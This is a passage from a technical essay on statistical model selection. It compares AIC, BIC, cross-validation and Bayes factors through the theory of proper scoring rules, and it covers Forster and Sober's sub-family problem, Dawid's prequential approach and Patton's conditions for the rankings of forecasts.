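The averaged density is the limit of genuine forecasts as the range of plausible means becomes ever wider. The match also depends on every observation having the same known variance, so it doesn't make AIC a proper score in general.

### A family built around the best-fitting curve

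In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober introduced AIC to the philosophy of science and, in the same paper, described a way to get around its penalty, which they called the sub-family problem. Suppose the candidates are polynomials up to degree three, with normal noise of variance 1. An analyst fits the cubic, which has four coefficients, and then adds a new candidate family containing only the fitted curve. This family fits as well as the cubic but has no adjustable parameters and so no penalty. Its AIC is 8 points lower than the cubic's, and no other family of polynomials up to degree three can have a lower one. If such families are allowed, choosing the lowest AIC amounts to choosing the best fit.

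The same trick works in the running example. A one-member family with its mean fixed at *ȳ* has an average AIC of 282.8, 1 point better than the true distribution's, but twice its expected score on new data is 284.8.

Forster and Sober replied that an estimate can be unbiased in general and still be known to be wrong in a particular case. In their example, someone weighs an object on a kitchen scale, then adds 10 kilograms if a coin lands heads or subtracts 10 if it lands tails. This procedure is unbiased over many tosses, but if the scale reads 7 kilograms and the coin lands heads, everyone who saw the coin knows that 17 is too high. They called such an estimate epistemically biased. In their view the AIC of the tailored curve is also epistemically biased, because when a very small family lies very close to the data, part of its fit is probably due to noise.

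Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, object that this reasoning would also count against a legitimate theory. If a theory specified one cubic before anyone collected the data, and that cubic turned out to be the best-fitting one, the family would be just as small and just as close to the data. Yet the match would be excellent evidence for the theory.

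According to Fatollahi and Alishahi, the two cases differ in what each person would have done with other data. The theorist would have kept the same curve, so its AIC is an unbiased estimate. The analyst who copied the fitted cubic would have copied a different one. Because that analyst always scores the best-fitting cubic on the data used to fit it, the average AIC over repeated data sets is lower than that of any fixed cubic, including the true curve if it is a cubic.

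They checked this by simulating ten million data sets of 100 observations from a fifth-degree polynomial with noise. With their results doubled to match the scale of AIC, the copied curve looked better than it was by 8.0 points on average. They also entered a fixed curve chosen to be close to the truth. When the fitted cubic landed near this curve, the fixed curve's AIC was 6.4 points better than the cubic's, and only 0.9 of those points were error.

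From this they derive an "Independent Motivation Requirement", under which weighing fit against simplicity is reliable only if the analyst has a reason, independent of the current data, for considering each candidate. Their diagnosis seems right, and scoring rules have a similar condition, that the forecast must come before the outcome. But the requirement is partly too strict and partly too vague. For AIC to be unbiased, the curve only has to be chosen without looking at the data, even if it is picked at random. Good reasons matter mainly because they keep the list of candidates short. Fatollahi and Alishahi note that an analyst who enters every possible cubic as its own one-member family ends up with the best-fitting curve again, although none of the families was tailored to the data.

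The requirement is vague for the many analyses that lie between the two cases. If an analyst plots the data, notices a bend and drops the straight line from the candidates, the data have influenced the choice a little, but the requirement doesn't determine how much to add to AIC.

Bradley Efron's effective degrees of freedom put a number on this influence. For observations with noise variance *σ*² and fitted values *ŷ*ᵢ, they are

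$$\mathrm{edf}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i),$$

where the covariance is taken over repeated data sets and includes every step of the procedure. The more closely the fitted values follow the noise in the data, the larger the number. It is 0 for a curve stated in advance and 4 for a fitted cubic, even if the analyst presents the cubic as a family with no parameters. The gap between the expected sums of squares on new and old data is exactly 2*σ*² times this number for any fitting procedure. This closes the loophole more cleanly than a rule about motives, but someone has to know the whole procedure, which nobody can read off the final model.

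The same problem arises in ordinary data analysis whenever it includes a search. Tian, Hurvich and Simonoff (2019), in *On the Use of Information Criteria for Subset Selection*, simulated regressions in which a search finds the best subset of predictors of each size and a criterion is then used to choose the size. One setting had 200 observations and 180 uncorrelated predictors, six of which affected the outcome strongly. When AICc was computed by counting only the predictors in the final subset, the error in the fitted means was 392% higher than with the best subset available. With an approximate count of the effective degrees of freedom, it was 1% higher. With a weaker signal the figures were 132% and 22%, so the approximate count still reduced the error a lot but did not match the best subset.

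### Why propriety does not explain the penalty

Akaike's second-order expansion uses the smoothness of the logarithmic score but not its propriety. It works for any smooth loss, provided the parameters minimise the total loss on the old data. The optimism is still approximately tr(*J*⁻¹*K*), with both matrices computed from that loss instead of the logarithmic score.

The cubed distance between a forecast probability and the outcome resembles the Brier score but is improper. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% minimises the expected loss by reporting about 60%. On Akaike's 70 wet days in 100, minimising this loss gives a forecast of 60.4%. The formula gives an optimism of 0.19 for the total loss of about 11, and adding the two correctly estimates the fitted forecast's loss on 100 new days. The corrected criterion would still rank a model that always forecasts 60% above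 one that always forecasts the true 70%, because the loss it estimates is improper.

Under a proper score, no forecast has a better expected score than the truth. If the score is strictly proper and the model contains the truth, the fitted parameters also approach the true ones as the data accumulate. The cubed distance has neither property, since more data only bring its forecast closer to 60.4% instead of the true probability.

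The simple form of AIC's penalty has a separate source, the equality of *J* and *K* for the logarithmic score when the model is true. Other proper scores generally lack this property. For the Brier score and one fitted chance of rain, *J* is 2 and *K* is 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the true chance. The optimism is

$$\frac{K}{J}=2q(1-q),$$

or 0.42 points over the whole data set if the true chance is 70%, 0.50 if it is 50% and 0.02 if it is 1%. A model with separate chances for a rainy season at 50% and a dry season at 1% needs a correction of 0.52. Nearly all of that comes from the rainy season's parameter, whereas AIC charges the same for both.

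Squared error is a partial exception. The gap of 2*σ*² per regression coefficient holds for any noise with constant variance, normal or not. Each coefficient therefore adds the same penalty, but the size of the penalty depends on that variance, which usually has to be estimated.

Some criteria of this kind keep the logarithmic score as the target but allow other ways of fitting. *Prior Intensified Information Criterion* (2021) describes this work, including the generalised information criterion that Sadanori Konishi and Genshiro Kitagawa published in 1996, whose penalty depends on the estimator. Suppose an analyst in the running example distrusts large values and uses half the sample mean as the estimate. This estimate moves only half as much with the noise as the full mean does, so the correct penalty is 1 instead of 2.

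Others change the target, often because the logarithmic score is sensitive to outliers. An observation 10 standard deviations from the centre of a normal forecast with variance 1 has a logarithmic score 50 points worse than one at the centre. Under the quadratic score the difference never exceeds 0.8, however far away the outlier is. The Tsallis score, also known as the density power score, has an adjustable constant α and ranges from the logarithmic score at α = 0 to the quadratic score at α = 1.

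*Robust statistical modeling of monthly rainfall* (2019) uses a criterion from this family to choose among rainfall models. The criterion selects the same model as AIC when α is 0, but for other values the choice can depend on α, which the analyst has to set first. *An Exponential-Polynomial Divergence-based Robust Information Criterion for Linear Panel Data Models* (2026) proposes a criterion with a more flexible divergence and says that the practical usefulness of such criteria remains underexplored. *Posterior covariance information criterion for general loss functions* (2022) takes a related Bayesian approach, calculating the correction for a general loss from posterior covariances.

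Another motive is computational. Some models specify a density only up to a constant that is too hard to calculate, so maximum likelihood and AIC cannot be used. Matsuda, Uehara and Hyvärinen (2019), in *Information Criteria for Non-normalized Models*, repeated the three-part split of the optimism for two methods that avoid calculating the constant. Score matching minimises the Hyvärinen score. Noise contrastive estimation treats the constant as one more parameter and fits the model by learning to distinguish the data from artificial noise. In their simulations, both resulting criteria selected suitable models.

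The penalty for the Hyvärinen score is not a count of parameters, even when the model is true. For a normal distribution with variance *v*, the large-sample optimism is 1/*v* for fitting the mean and 2/*v* for fitting the variance. With the logarithmic score, the optimism is 1 for each.

### Is prediction the right aim?

Forster and Sober interpret AIC as an estimate of predictive accuracy, their name for Akaike's target with its sign reversed. Their interpretation gives a reason for testing hypotheses already known to be false and for declining to reject them, as scientists often do.

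Sober's example is the hypothesis that two large populations of corn plants have exactly the same mean height. Nobody could believe this, but a model that assumes it may predict better than a true model with two separate means. Suppose heights have a standard deviation of 5 inches and each sample contains 50 plants. A shared mean predicts better if the true means differ by less than 1 inch. With Sober's sample means of 62 and 64 inches, AIC favours separate means by only 2 points.

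Under a strictly proper score, the true distribution has the best expected score, so seeking truth and seeking predictive accuracy come to the same thing when comparing single distributions. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had suggested that this holds generally, but it can fail for families of distributions, because the family that contains the truth may predict worse once its parameters have to be estimated. Sober's slogan is "instrumentalism for models, realism for fitted models". He applies instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for making predictions, only to families with adjustable parameters. Choosing between fitted models is a judgement about which is closer to the truth, even though neither is exactly true.

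Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, thinks this understates what AIC does. He argues that AIC is a method for finding the truth, because its derivation assumes that the true distribution lies in the model, and the expected logarithmic score is best at that distribution. In his account, the simplicity penalty merely stands in for background facts about how the data arose. Norton is right that the penalty follows from such assumptions and not from a general principle that nature is simple. But his argument about truth applies to single distributions, and AIC compares families. In the running example with a true mean of 0.05, AIC on average favours the false zero-mean model.

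Norton's best example is an archaeological site where researchers map bone fragments to find out whether they came from one source or two. There are no more fragments to predict, and they only want to know whether the true distribution has one peak or two. A model with the wrong number of peaks could still have the better expected score if the second peak is small and there are few fragments. AIC would then tend to favor the wrong number of peaks, although it would be working as intended.

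Myrvold and Harper accept prediction as an aim but think it is not enough on its own. AIC rewards success in predicting repetitions of the same experiment, but science also has to anticipate new ones. They illustrate this with the six planets known to Newton. Kepler's harmonic law makes a planet's period proportional to its distance from the sun raised to the power 3/2. It gives Saturn a period of 29.54 years, while the actual figure is 29.42. A fourth-degree polynomial in the distance can fit the six periods more closely. If all future data were further measurements of the same six planets, the polynomial would eventually be the better predictor, but it would be unreliable at other distances.

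A stricter test can show that the polynomial predicts badly. If we fit its five coefficients to the five innermost planets, it gives Saturn, the sixth, a period of roughly 53 years. But leaving out whole planets changes what counts as new data, and neither AIC nor the definition of a proper score determines which kind of new data is relevant. Such a test also cannot cover distances at which there are no planets. The philosopher Howard Stein asked what evidence Newton had against a force that followed the inverse-square law only in the narrow ranges of distance where the planets move and departed wildly from it elsewhere. That force would predict every repeated observation of the planets as well as the inverse-square law does.

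Myrvold and Harper answer that a good theory also lets us measure its causes in several ways from the data, with results that agree. Under the inverse-square law, each planet's orbit gives an estimate of the sun's pull at any chosen distance. At seven times the earth's distance, the six estimates of the acceleration lie between 0.8055 and 0.8120 astronomical units per year squared. The orbits also hardly rotate, which independently measures the exponent, because any exponent other than −2 would make them rotate. The polynomial's coefficients measure nothing of this kind. Myrvold and Harper think this agreement was enough to dismiss Stein's alternatives even before Halley's comet, whose orbit crosses a far wider range of distances, returned in 1759 as the mathematician Alexis Clairaut had predicted.

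## Cross-validation, BIC and Bayes factors as uses of the logarithmic score

Several alternatives to AIC also add up logarithmic scores, but for different forecasts. Cross-validation, for example, can fit a polynomial to five planets and test it on the sixth, whereas AIC fits all six and adds a penalty. Like AIC, these alternatives reduce to the total logarithmic score (doubled in some cases) when a model has no fitted parameters. In the running example, they therefore give the same score to the zero-mean model, apart from any doubling, and differ only on the free-mean model.

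### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model to every observation except one, scores the fitted model's forecast for the missing observation, and repeats this for each observation in turn. With θ̂₋ᵢ for the maximum likelihood estimate without observation *i*, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p_{\hat\theta_{-i}}(y_i).$$

No forecast in this sum uses the outcome it is scored on, so there is no optimism to correct. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed that in large samples the sum still approximately equals the fitted model's score on its own data plus a penalty, which is AIC's penalty if the model contains the true distribution.

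The argument uses the matrices *J* and *K* from the derivation of AIC. Let *s*ᵢ′ be the slope of observation *i*'s score at the full estimate θ̂. The total score has slope zero there, so once we remove observation *i*, the remaining total has slope −*s*ᵢ′. Its curvature is about *nJ*, so its minimum lies at

$$\hat\theta_{-i}\approx\hat\theta+\frac1n J^{-1}s_i'.$$

Leaving out an observation shifts the estimate in a direction that worsens that observation's score by about *s*ᵢ′ᵀ*J*⁻¹*s*ᵢ′/*n*. Adding this up over all observations gives tr(*J*⁻¹*K*), which is TIC's penalty before doubling, because the average of *s*ᵢ′*s*ᵢ′ᵀ estimates *K*.

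In the running example, leaving out *y*ᵢ multiplies its error, *y*ᵢ − *ȳ*, by 100/99, so the cross-validated sum of squares is (100/99)² times the ordinary one. The ordinary sum averages 99, so the cross-validated sum averages 101.01, while AIC's estimate averages 101. The extra 0.01 arises because each forecast uses 99 observations instead of 100.

In the earlier example, where the true variance is 2 but the model assumes 1, the correct figure is 202. The cross-validated sum averages 202.02, while AIC's estimate averages 200. Cross-validation adjusts to the misspecification automatically because it scales up the model's actual errors, whereas AIC adds a fixed amount.

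The two methods also nearly agree on Akaike's 100 days, 70 of them wet. Twice the leave-one-out score is 124.21, and AIC is 124.17. With one wet day in 100, however, AIC is 13.2 and the leave-one-out score is infinite, because when the wet day is left out, the other 99 days are all dry and the fitted chance of rain is zero. If the true chance of rain is 1%, about 37% of samples of 100 days contain exactly one wet day, so the large-sample agreement between the methods can require a lot of data.

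Analysts often leave out more than one observation at a time, mainly to reduce the number of fits, and this changes the penalty. If we fit the free-mean model to *m* observations and score it on others, each squared error averages 1 + 1/*m*. Scaled to 100 observations, the sum is 101.1 if we fit to 90 and leave out ten, 102 if we fit to half, and 110 if we fit to only ten. For regression, Ding and colleagues describe cross-validation as behaving like AIC if the part left out becomes negligible compared with the part used for fitting, and like BIC, which has a heavier penalty, if the part left out becomes overwhelmingly larger.

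### Bayes factors and one-step-ahead forecasts

Bayesian statisticians compare two models by the Bayes factor, the probability (or density) of the data under one model divided by the probability under the other. When neither model has fitted parameters, the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is Good's weight of evidence, is the difference between the models' total logarithmic scores. Gneiting and Raftery point out that Bayes factors can therefore compare any two sources of probability forecasts, including forecasters who have no model.

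A model with parameters needs a prior distribution π(*θ*), which states how plausible each parameter value is before anyone sees the data. Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives the marginal likelihood,

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\int p_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_n)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The marginal likelihood is a single probability forecast for the whole data set, fully specified before the data arrive. Minus its logarithm is therefore a strictly proper score of the model and prior together, and it needs no penalty. Lv and Liu express the difference from AIC in terms of Kullback-Leibler divergence. With equal prior probabilities for the models, choosing the highest marginal likelihood is meant to minimize the divergence between the model's averaged forecast and the truth, while AIC is meant to minimize the divergence between the fitted model and the truth.

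In 1984 Philip Dawid rewrote the marginal likelihood as a series of forecasts, using the same step-by-step product that applied to Akaike's kiln series:

$$-\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Each term is the logarithmic score of a forecast for the next observation, made from the prior and all earlier observations. Dawid called this approach prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". The Bayes factor therefore favours the model that would have forecast the data better from the first observation onwards.

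The early forecasts are the expensive ones. Suppose we start the free-mean model with no information about the mean and score it from the second observation. After *i* − 1 observations, its forecast for the next is a normal distribution centred on their average, with variance 1 + 1/(*i* − 1) to allow for the uncertainty in the mean. On average, twice its logarithmic score is worse than that of the true distribution by exactly log(*i*/(*i* − 1)). This is 0.69 for the second observation and 0.01 for the hundredth. Over all 99 forecasts, the excess is

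$$\sum_{i=2}^{100}\log\frac{i}{i-1}=\log 100=4.6,$$

and half of it comes from the first nine forecasts. If we instead estimate the mean from all 100 observations and forecast 100 new ones, the excess is only 1, because every forecast has the benefit of the full data set. The Bayes factor includes the cost of learning the parameter from scratch, but AIC includes only the error that remains at the end.

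The marginal likelihood of independent observations does not depend on their order. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) uses this to express the marginal likelihood as a form of cross-validation. It averages the score for a held-out observation when the model is conditioned on no data, then on one observation, and so on up to *n* − 1, each time over every possible choice of observations. These *n* averages sum to minus the log marginal likelihood. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses only the last average, with *n* − 1 observations, and counts it *n* times. *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores* (Porta Mana, 2019) gives the same relation in terms of leave-one-out scores on all subsets of the data.

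### BIC and the choice of prior

Gideon Schwarz introduced the Bayesian information criterion in 1978 as an approximation to minus twice the log marginal likelihood:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L(\hat\theta)+k\log n.$$

BIC does not include the prior. In a large sample, only parameter values close to the maximum likelihood estimate contribute much to the average of the likelihood over the prior. The width of this region shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for each parameter, so the average is roughly the maximised likelihood times *n* to the power −*k*/2. BIC is minus twice the logarithm of this approximation. For 100 observations, each parameter adds 4.6 to BIC, the same penalty as for the sequential forecasts.

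The figures match only approximately because they have different baselines. BIC's 4.6 is measured from the fitted model's score on its own data, which averages 1 point better than the truth's on the doubled scale, while the sequential loss is measured from the truth's score. BIC omits constants of this size because they do not grow with the sample.

Gneiting and Raftery justify using BIC to compare forecasting rules by citing another result of Dawid's, that the ratio between BIC's score and the log marginal likelihood tends to 1. This is weak support on its own, because total scores grow in proportion to the sample size and BIC's penalty grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. The ratio would therefore also tend to 1 with AIC's penalty, and usually with no penalty at all. Schwarz's expansion is better evidence, because the terms it drops stay bounded as the sample grows. Lv and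 Liu warn that this is no longer clear when the model is misspecified, and they derive a version of BIC with an added term for misspecification.

The terms that BIC leaves out include the prior, which can matter a great deal. In the running example, suppose the prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation *τ*. Twice the log Bayes factor in favour of the free-mean model is then

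$$\frac{100\,\tau^2}{1+100\,\tau^2}\,100\,\bar y^2-\log(1+100\,\tau^2).$$

With *τ* = 1, the penalty is 4.6, almost the same as BIC's. It rises to 9.2 with *τ* = 10 and 13.8 with *τ* = 100. An analyst who widens the prior to be cautious about the mean imposes a heavy penalty on estimating it, because the first forecast becomes so spread out that it gives almost any outcome a very low density.

Fong and Holmes simulated the effect with 100 observations from a straight line with a slope of 0.5. With a prior variance of 1 for the slope, the line had a better total logarithmic score than a constant (156.3 against 158.8, where lower is better). With a prior variance of 10,000, the line's score rose to 160.8, so the constant had the higher marginal likelihood.

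Their remedy is to let the model learn from some of the data first and score only its later forecasts. When the model first learned from half the data, the line scored about 3.5 points better with either prior. This seems sensible if the prior was chosen only for convenience, but the analyst must then choose how much data to use for learning before scoring starts, and that choice affects the penalty. Ding and colleagues report that, in regression, sequential squared errors summed from the start behave like BIC, while those summed only over a final fraction of the data that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows can behave like AIC.

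### Error rates with 100 observations

For the two models in the running example, AIC and BIC differ only in how large the sample mean must be before they select the free-mean model. BIC's penalty of 4.6 raises the threshold from AIC's 0.141 to 0.215.

The table shows how often each criterion selects the free-mean model, and the expected sum of squares on 100 new observations if the analyst uses the selected model. That expected sum is 101 if the analyst always uses the free-mean model.

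| True mean | Zero-mean model's sum | AIC selects free mean | BIC selects free mean | Sum after AIC | Sum after BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16% | 3% | 100.6 | 100.2 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 35% | 13% | 101.2 | 101.2 |
| 0.2 | 104 | 72% | 44% | 101.6 | 102.7 |
| 0.3 | 109 | 94% | 80% | 101.3 | 102.3 |
| 0.5 | 125 | over 99% | over 99% | 101.0 | 101.0 |

If the true mean is 0, the parameter is unnecessary, and AIC includes it five times as often as BIC does. If the true mean is 0.2, estimating the parameter improves the forecasts, and BIC leaves it out more than half the time. Using BIC instead of AIC gains 0.4 points when the mean is 0 and loses 1.1 points when it is 0.2. An analyst with a serious reason to think the mean could be exactly zero, such as a physical law, might still prefer BIC. In most applied work, small effects are more plausible than effects of exactly zero, which favours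 AIC.

The 5% significance test rejects a mean of zero when the sample mean is more than 0.196 from zero, so it behaves more like BIC than AIC here. With a true mean of 0.2, it gives an expected sum of 102.4. Yang (2006), in *Prediction/Estimation with Simple Linear Models*, compared such methods for a regression with one uncertain slope and also found that the 5% test performs poorly for estimation.

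Collecting more data does not reduce AIC's 16% error rate. Stone noted that when two nested models (one a special case of the other) are both true, the larger one's gain in fit follows a fixed distribution in large samples. With one extra parameter, the gain in the doubled score is distributed as a squared standard normal variable, which exceeds AIC's threshold of 2 with a probability of 16%. Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same error rate in large samples. BIC's threshold rises with the sample size, so its error rate falls from 3% at 100 observations to 0.2% at 10,000.

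### Consistency, efficiency and Yang's theorem

A criterion is **consistent** if the probability that it selects the best model tends to 1 as the sample grows. When several candidates contain the truth, the best is the smallest of them. BIC is consistent in this setting under standard conditions, and AIC is not. A criterion is **asymptotically efficient** if the model it selects eventually predicts as well as the best candidate, in the sense that the ratio of their excess losses over the true distribution tends to 1. AIC has this property when no candidate contains the truth and the size of the best candidate keeps growing with the sample. BIC has it when one of a fixed set of candidates is true.

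Ding and colleagues illustrated this with autoregressive models fitted to 500 observations, averaging over 100 simulated series. They divided the best candidate's excess loss by the selected model's, so a ratio of 1 means the selected model did as well as the best candidate.

| Process that generated the data | AIC | BIC | Bridge criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 3 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Order 10 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
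| No finite order | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

BIC was almost perfect when the true model was small and much worse than AIC otherwise. The true order-10 process was among the candidates, but BIC selected an average order of only 4, because 500 observations were too few for the remaining coefficients to overcome its penalty. Having the true model among the candidates is therefore not enough reason to use BIC. The bridge criterion, which Ding and Yang helped to develop, penalises small models heavily and eases the penalty for larger ones. It is efficient whether or not a candidate is true, and consistent if one is. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) uses the data to choose between AIC and BIC, which is another way to achieve efficiency in both settings.

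Combining consistency with the best possible worst-case error is harder. Efficiency treats the true distribution as fixed while the sample grows. A criterion is **minimax-rate optimal** if its largest expected error, over all the true distributions under consideration, shrinks at the fastest rate any estimator can achieve. AIC has this property for a range of regression problems. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no consistent criterion can have it for regression, and that averaging the models, weighted by their Bayesian probabilities, does not have it either.

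In the running example, suppose the true mean is 3/√*n*, which is 0.3 for 100 observations, 0.03 for 10,000 and 0.003 for a million. The true mean is always three standard errors from zero, so the evidence for a nonzero mean is equally strong at each size. AIC selects the free-mean model 94% of the time at every size. BIC selects it 80% of the time at 100 observations, 49% at 10,000 and 24% at a million. When predicting as many new observations as the sample contains, the zero-mean model has an expected sum of squared errors 9 higher than predicting with the true mean would give, and the free-mean model's is 1 higher.

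Changing the threshold would not help if the criterion stayed consistent. Consistency requires the chance of selecting the free-mean model to tend to zero when the true mean is 0. Samples with a true mean of 3/√*n* overlap so much with those from a true mean of 0 that the chance must tend to zero for them too. The excess then approaches 9, and replacing 3 with a larger number makes this limit as large as we like. BIC's largest excess is 2.8 at 100 observations, 5.2 at 10,000 and 7.7 at a million, while AIC's stays at about 1.7.

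*Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives regressions in which BIC eventually selects the smaller of two models, even though the larger one better predicts an independent repetition of the same data. The difference in fit between the models stays bounded as the data accumulate, so any criterion whose penalty for extra parameters grows without limit eventually selects the smaller one.

The one-step-ahead decomposition suggests a partial remedy, which van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) illustrate in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* with the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. They compared two models that predict each character of the novel, one from the previous character and the other from the previous two. The simpler model forecast better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of 40,000 bits (logarithmic score in base 2). The larger model forecast better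 after that, but took until about character 310,000 to make up the lead. The Bayes factor correctly summarised the past forecasts, but for those 210,000 characters it favoured the model that had become the worse forecaster, so it was a poor guide to which model to use next.

Van Erven and colleagues therefore average over strategies that can switch models at any point, instead of over fixed models. The resulting forecast follows the larger model almost as soon as that model starts to do better. They prove that selecting models this way is consistent under conditions slightly stronger than those for Bayes factors, and that its forecasts reach the best worst-case rate in problems such as estimating a density with histograms, where no candidate is exactly true. Their claim to resolve the AIC-BIC dilemma is too strong for the choice between the zero-mean and free-mean models, because the argument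 from overlapping samples applies there to any consistent selection method, including theirs.

### Replacing the logarithmic score

Some Bayesians use a flat prior that treats every value of a mean as equally plausible. Such a prior is improper, meaning that its density integrates to infinity, so nothing determines its height *c*. This usually does no harm when estimating the mean, because *c* cancels. It does not cancel in a Bayes factor between models with different parameters. In the running example, twice the log Bayes factor in favour of the free-mean model is

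$$100\,\bar y^2-2.77+2\log c.$$

The free-mean model wins if the sample mean is more than 0.17 from zero when *c* = 1, or more than 0.41 from zero when *c* = 0.001. When *c* = 10, it wins whatever the data are.

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, avoid the problem by replacing the logarithmic score with the Hyvärinen score, which is the same for every *c*.

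The logarithmic score gives the same total whether we score the averaged forecast for the whole data set at once or one observation at a time, but the Hyvärinen score does not. When the variance is known, applying the Hyvärinen score to the whole data set at once reproduces AIC, so it is inconsistent. Dawid and Musio applied it one observation at a time, which made it consistent. With a true mean of 0 and 100 observations, the free-mean model scores worse than the zero-mean model by an average of 1 point when the data are scored all at once and about 5.2 points when they are scored one at a time. Only the second gap grows with the sample. Fong and Holmes prove that, for data whose order carries no information, the logarithmic score is the only score in a broad class whose total never depends on the order. Anyone who uses another score one observation at a time therefore has to choose an order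 or average over several.

Gneiting and Raftery proposed such an average, random-fold cross-validation, in 2005. For each observation, it draws a training set at random from the others, with every size from 0 to *n* − 1 equally likely, and scores the forecast made from it. They also suggested replacing the logarithmic score with other proper scores, such as the CRPS, in the Bayesian total, its one-step-ahead version and BIC, and conjectured that the resulting criteria would remain equivalent in large samples.

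Their conjecture is about ratios, and in that sense it is plausible because the part of the score that no forecast can avoid dominates every total. The ratio result for BIC was weak for the same reason. An equivalence precise enough to determine the penalty would need a different version of BIC. After *i* observations, estimation error is expected to worsen the next forecast's score by about tr(*J*⁻¹*K*)/(2*i*), with both matrices computed from the chosen score. These losses add up to about (tr(*J*⁻¹*K*)/2) log *n*, which equals BIC's (*k*/2) log *n* only if the trace equals *k*, the number of parameters. For the Brier score and a true chance of rain of 70%, the trace is 0.42 instead of 1.

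Dawid and Musio's results fit this formula. In their regressions with error variance *σ*², on a doubled scale like AIC's, the penalty is (log *n*)/*σ*² for each coefficient and twice that for an unknown variance. Under the Hyvärinen score, the trace for a variance is also twice the trace for a mean.

Recent weather models provide a practical reason to use other scores in this way. Many are neural networks that generate sample forecasts without a density, so neither a likelihood nor a logarithmic score is available. Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Prequential posteriors*, replace the log-likelihood in Bayesian updating with the accumulated score of one-step-ahead forecasts under another scoring rule. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting posterior concentrates on the parameters with the best one-step-ahead performance as data accumulate, even if the model is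 misspecified. They add that different scores can lead to different parameters.

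## Why proper scores disagree about imperfect models

Suppose it rains on 10% of days with a certain kind of weather. One model gives rain a 1% chance on all such days, and another gives it a 25% chance. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but they disagree about which model is worse. The Brier score's divergence is the squared distance from the true chance, which is 0.0081 for the 1% model and 0.0225 for the 25% model. The logarithmic score's divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0.144 for the 1% model and 0.072 for the 25% model.

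More data will not resolve the disagreement, because the two scores rank the models differently even on average. Over 1,000 such days, the 1% model's total Brier score is better than the 25% model's by an average of 14 points, but its total logarithmic score is worse by an average of 72. Neither model has fitted parameters, so the difference in AIC is twice the difference in logarithmic score, and AIC favours the 25% model by an average of 144 points. Propriety guarantees only that a forecast of 10%, the true probability, would beat both models on average, and neither model forecasts 10%.

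If an event's true probability is 10%, a forecast of 1% is as bad as one of 19% under the Brier score, since both miss by nine percentage points. Under the logarithmic score, the 1% forecast is about as bad as one of 33%.

### Costs at which a forecast misleads

The disagreement is easier to understand if we consider how people use the forecasts. Suppose that rain costs an unprotected person 1 and protection costs *c*, so protection is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above *c*. When the true chance is 10%, someone whose protection costs 0.05 should buy it. If they rely on the 1% model, they won't, and their expected loss will be 0.10 instead of 0.05. Someone whose protection costs 0.15 should go without, but if they rely on the 25% model, they will buy it and lose 0.15 instead of an expected 0.10. If protection costs less than 0.01 or more than 0.25, both models lead to the right decision.

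A proper score for a yes-or-no event adds up such losses over all possible costs, with a weight *w*(*c*) for each. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, use this form, which they take from earlier work by Andreas Buja and others. Written as penalties, it is

$$S(p,1)=\int_p^1(1-c)\,w(c)\,dc,\qquad S(p,0)=\int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

If it rains, people whose cost *c* is above the forecast *p* have no protection, and each would have saved 1 − *c* by buying it. If it stays dry, people whose cost is below *p* have wasted *c*. Adding up these losses over all costs gives the Brier score if every cost has a weight of 2, and the logarithmic score if the weight is 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is 4 at a cost of 0.5 and 51 at a cost of 0.02. The logarithmic score therefore mostly reflects the losses of people who can protect themselves cheaply, and the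 1% model misleads those people.

This also shows when all proper scores must rank two wrong forecasts the same way. If the true probability is below 25%, a forecast of 40% misleads everyone whom a forecast of 25% misleads, and others too, so every proper score ranks 25% ahead of 40%. Forecasts on opposite sides of the truth mislead different people, so their ranking depends on the score's weights.

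### When all proper scores agree

Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, sets out conditions that rule out reversals. Most of the paper concerns point forecasts, which are single numbers such as next year's inflation rate, but Patton proves the same result for full distributions and proper scores. Given enough data, all proper scores rank two forecasters in the same order if:

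- both use correctly specified models, so each states the true distribution given what they know;
- neither has any estimation error in their parameters;
- one of them knows everything the other knows, plus something that changes the forecast.

Under these conditions, the better-informed forecaster states the true distribution given all the information either forecaster has. Because the score is proper, no other forecast, including the other forecaster's, has a better expected score on any occasion.

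Patton then drops the conditions one at a time. The examples use a family of loss functions with an adjustable constant. Setting the constant to zero gives squared error, and other values put more weight on errors at high or low levels of the quantity. The mean is the best forecast under every loss in the family.

To illustrate misspecification, Patton uses a series in which each value depends on the previous five and compares two crude forecasts, the last value and the average of the last two. The last value does better when the constant is near zero, and the average does better further from zero. To illustrate estimation error, Patton compares autoregressive models of orders 2 and 5, each fitted to 36 observations. The order-5 model includes the true process and does better near zero, but the order-2 model does better once the constant is more than about 0.4 from zero in either direction.

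The condition about information fails if each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. In Patton's example, one forecaster sees a signal that moves the outcome up or down by 1 with equal probability. The other knows in advance whether there will be a crisis, which happens 5% of the time and lowers the outcome by 5. The crisis forecaster ranks first under loss functions that emphasise low values and second under those that emphasise high values.

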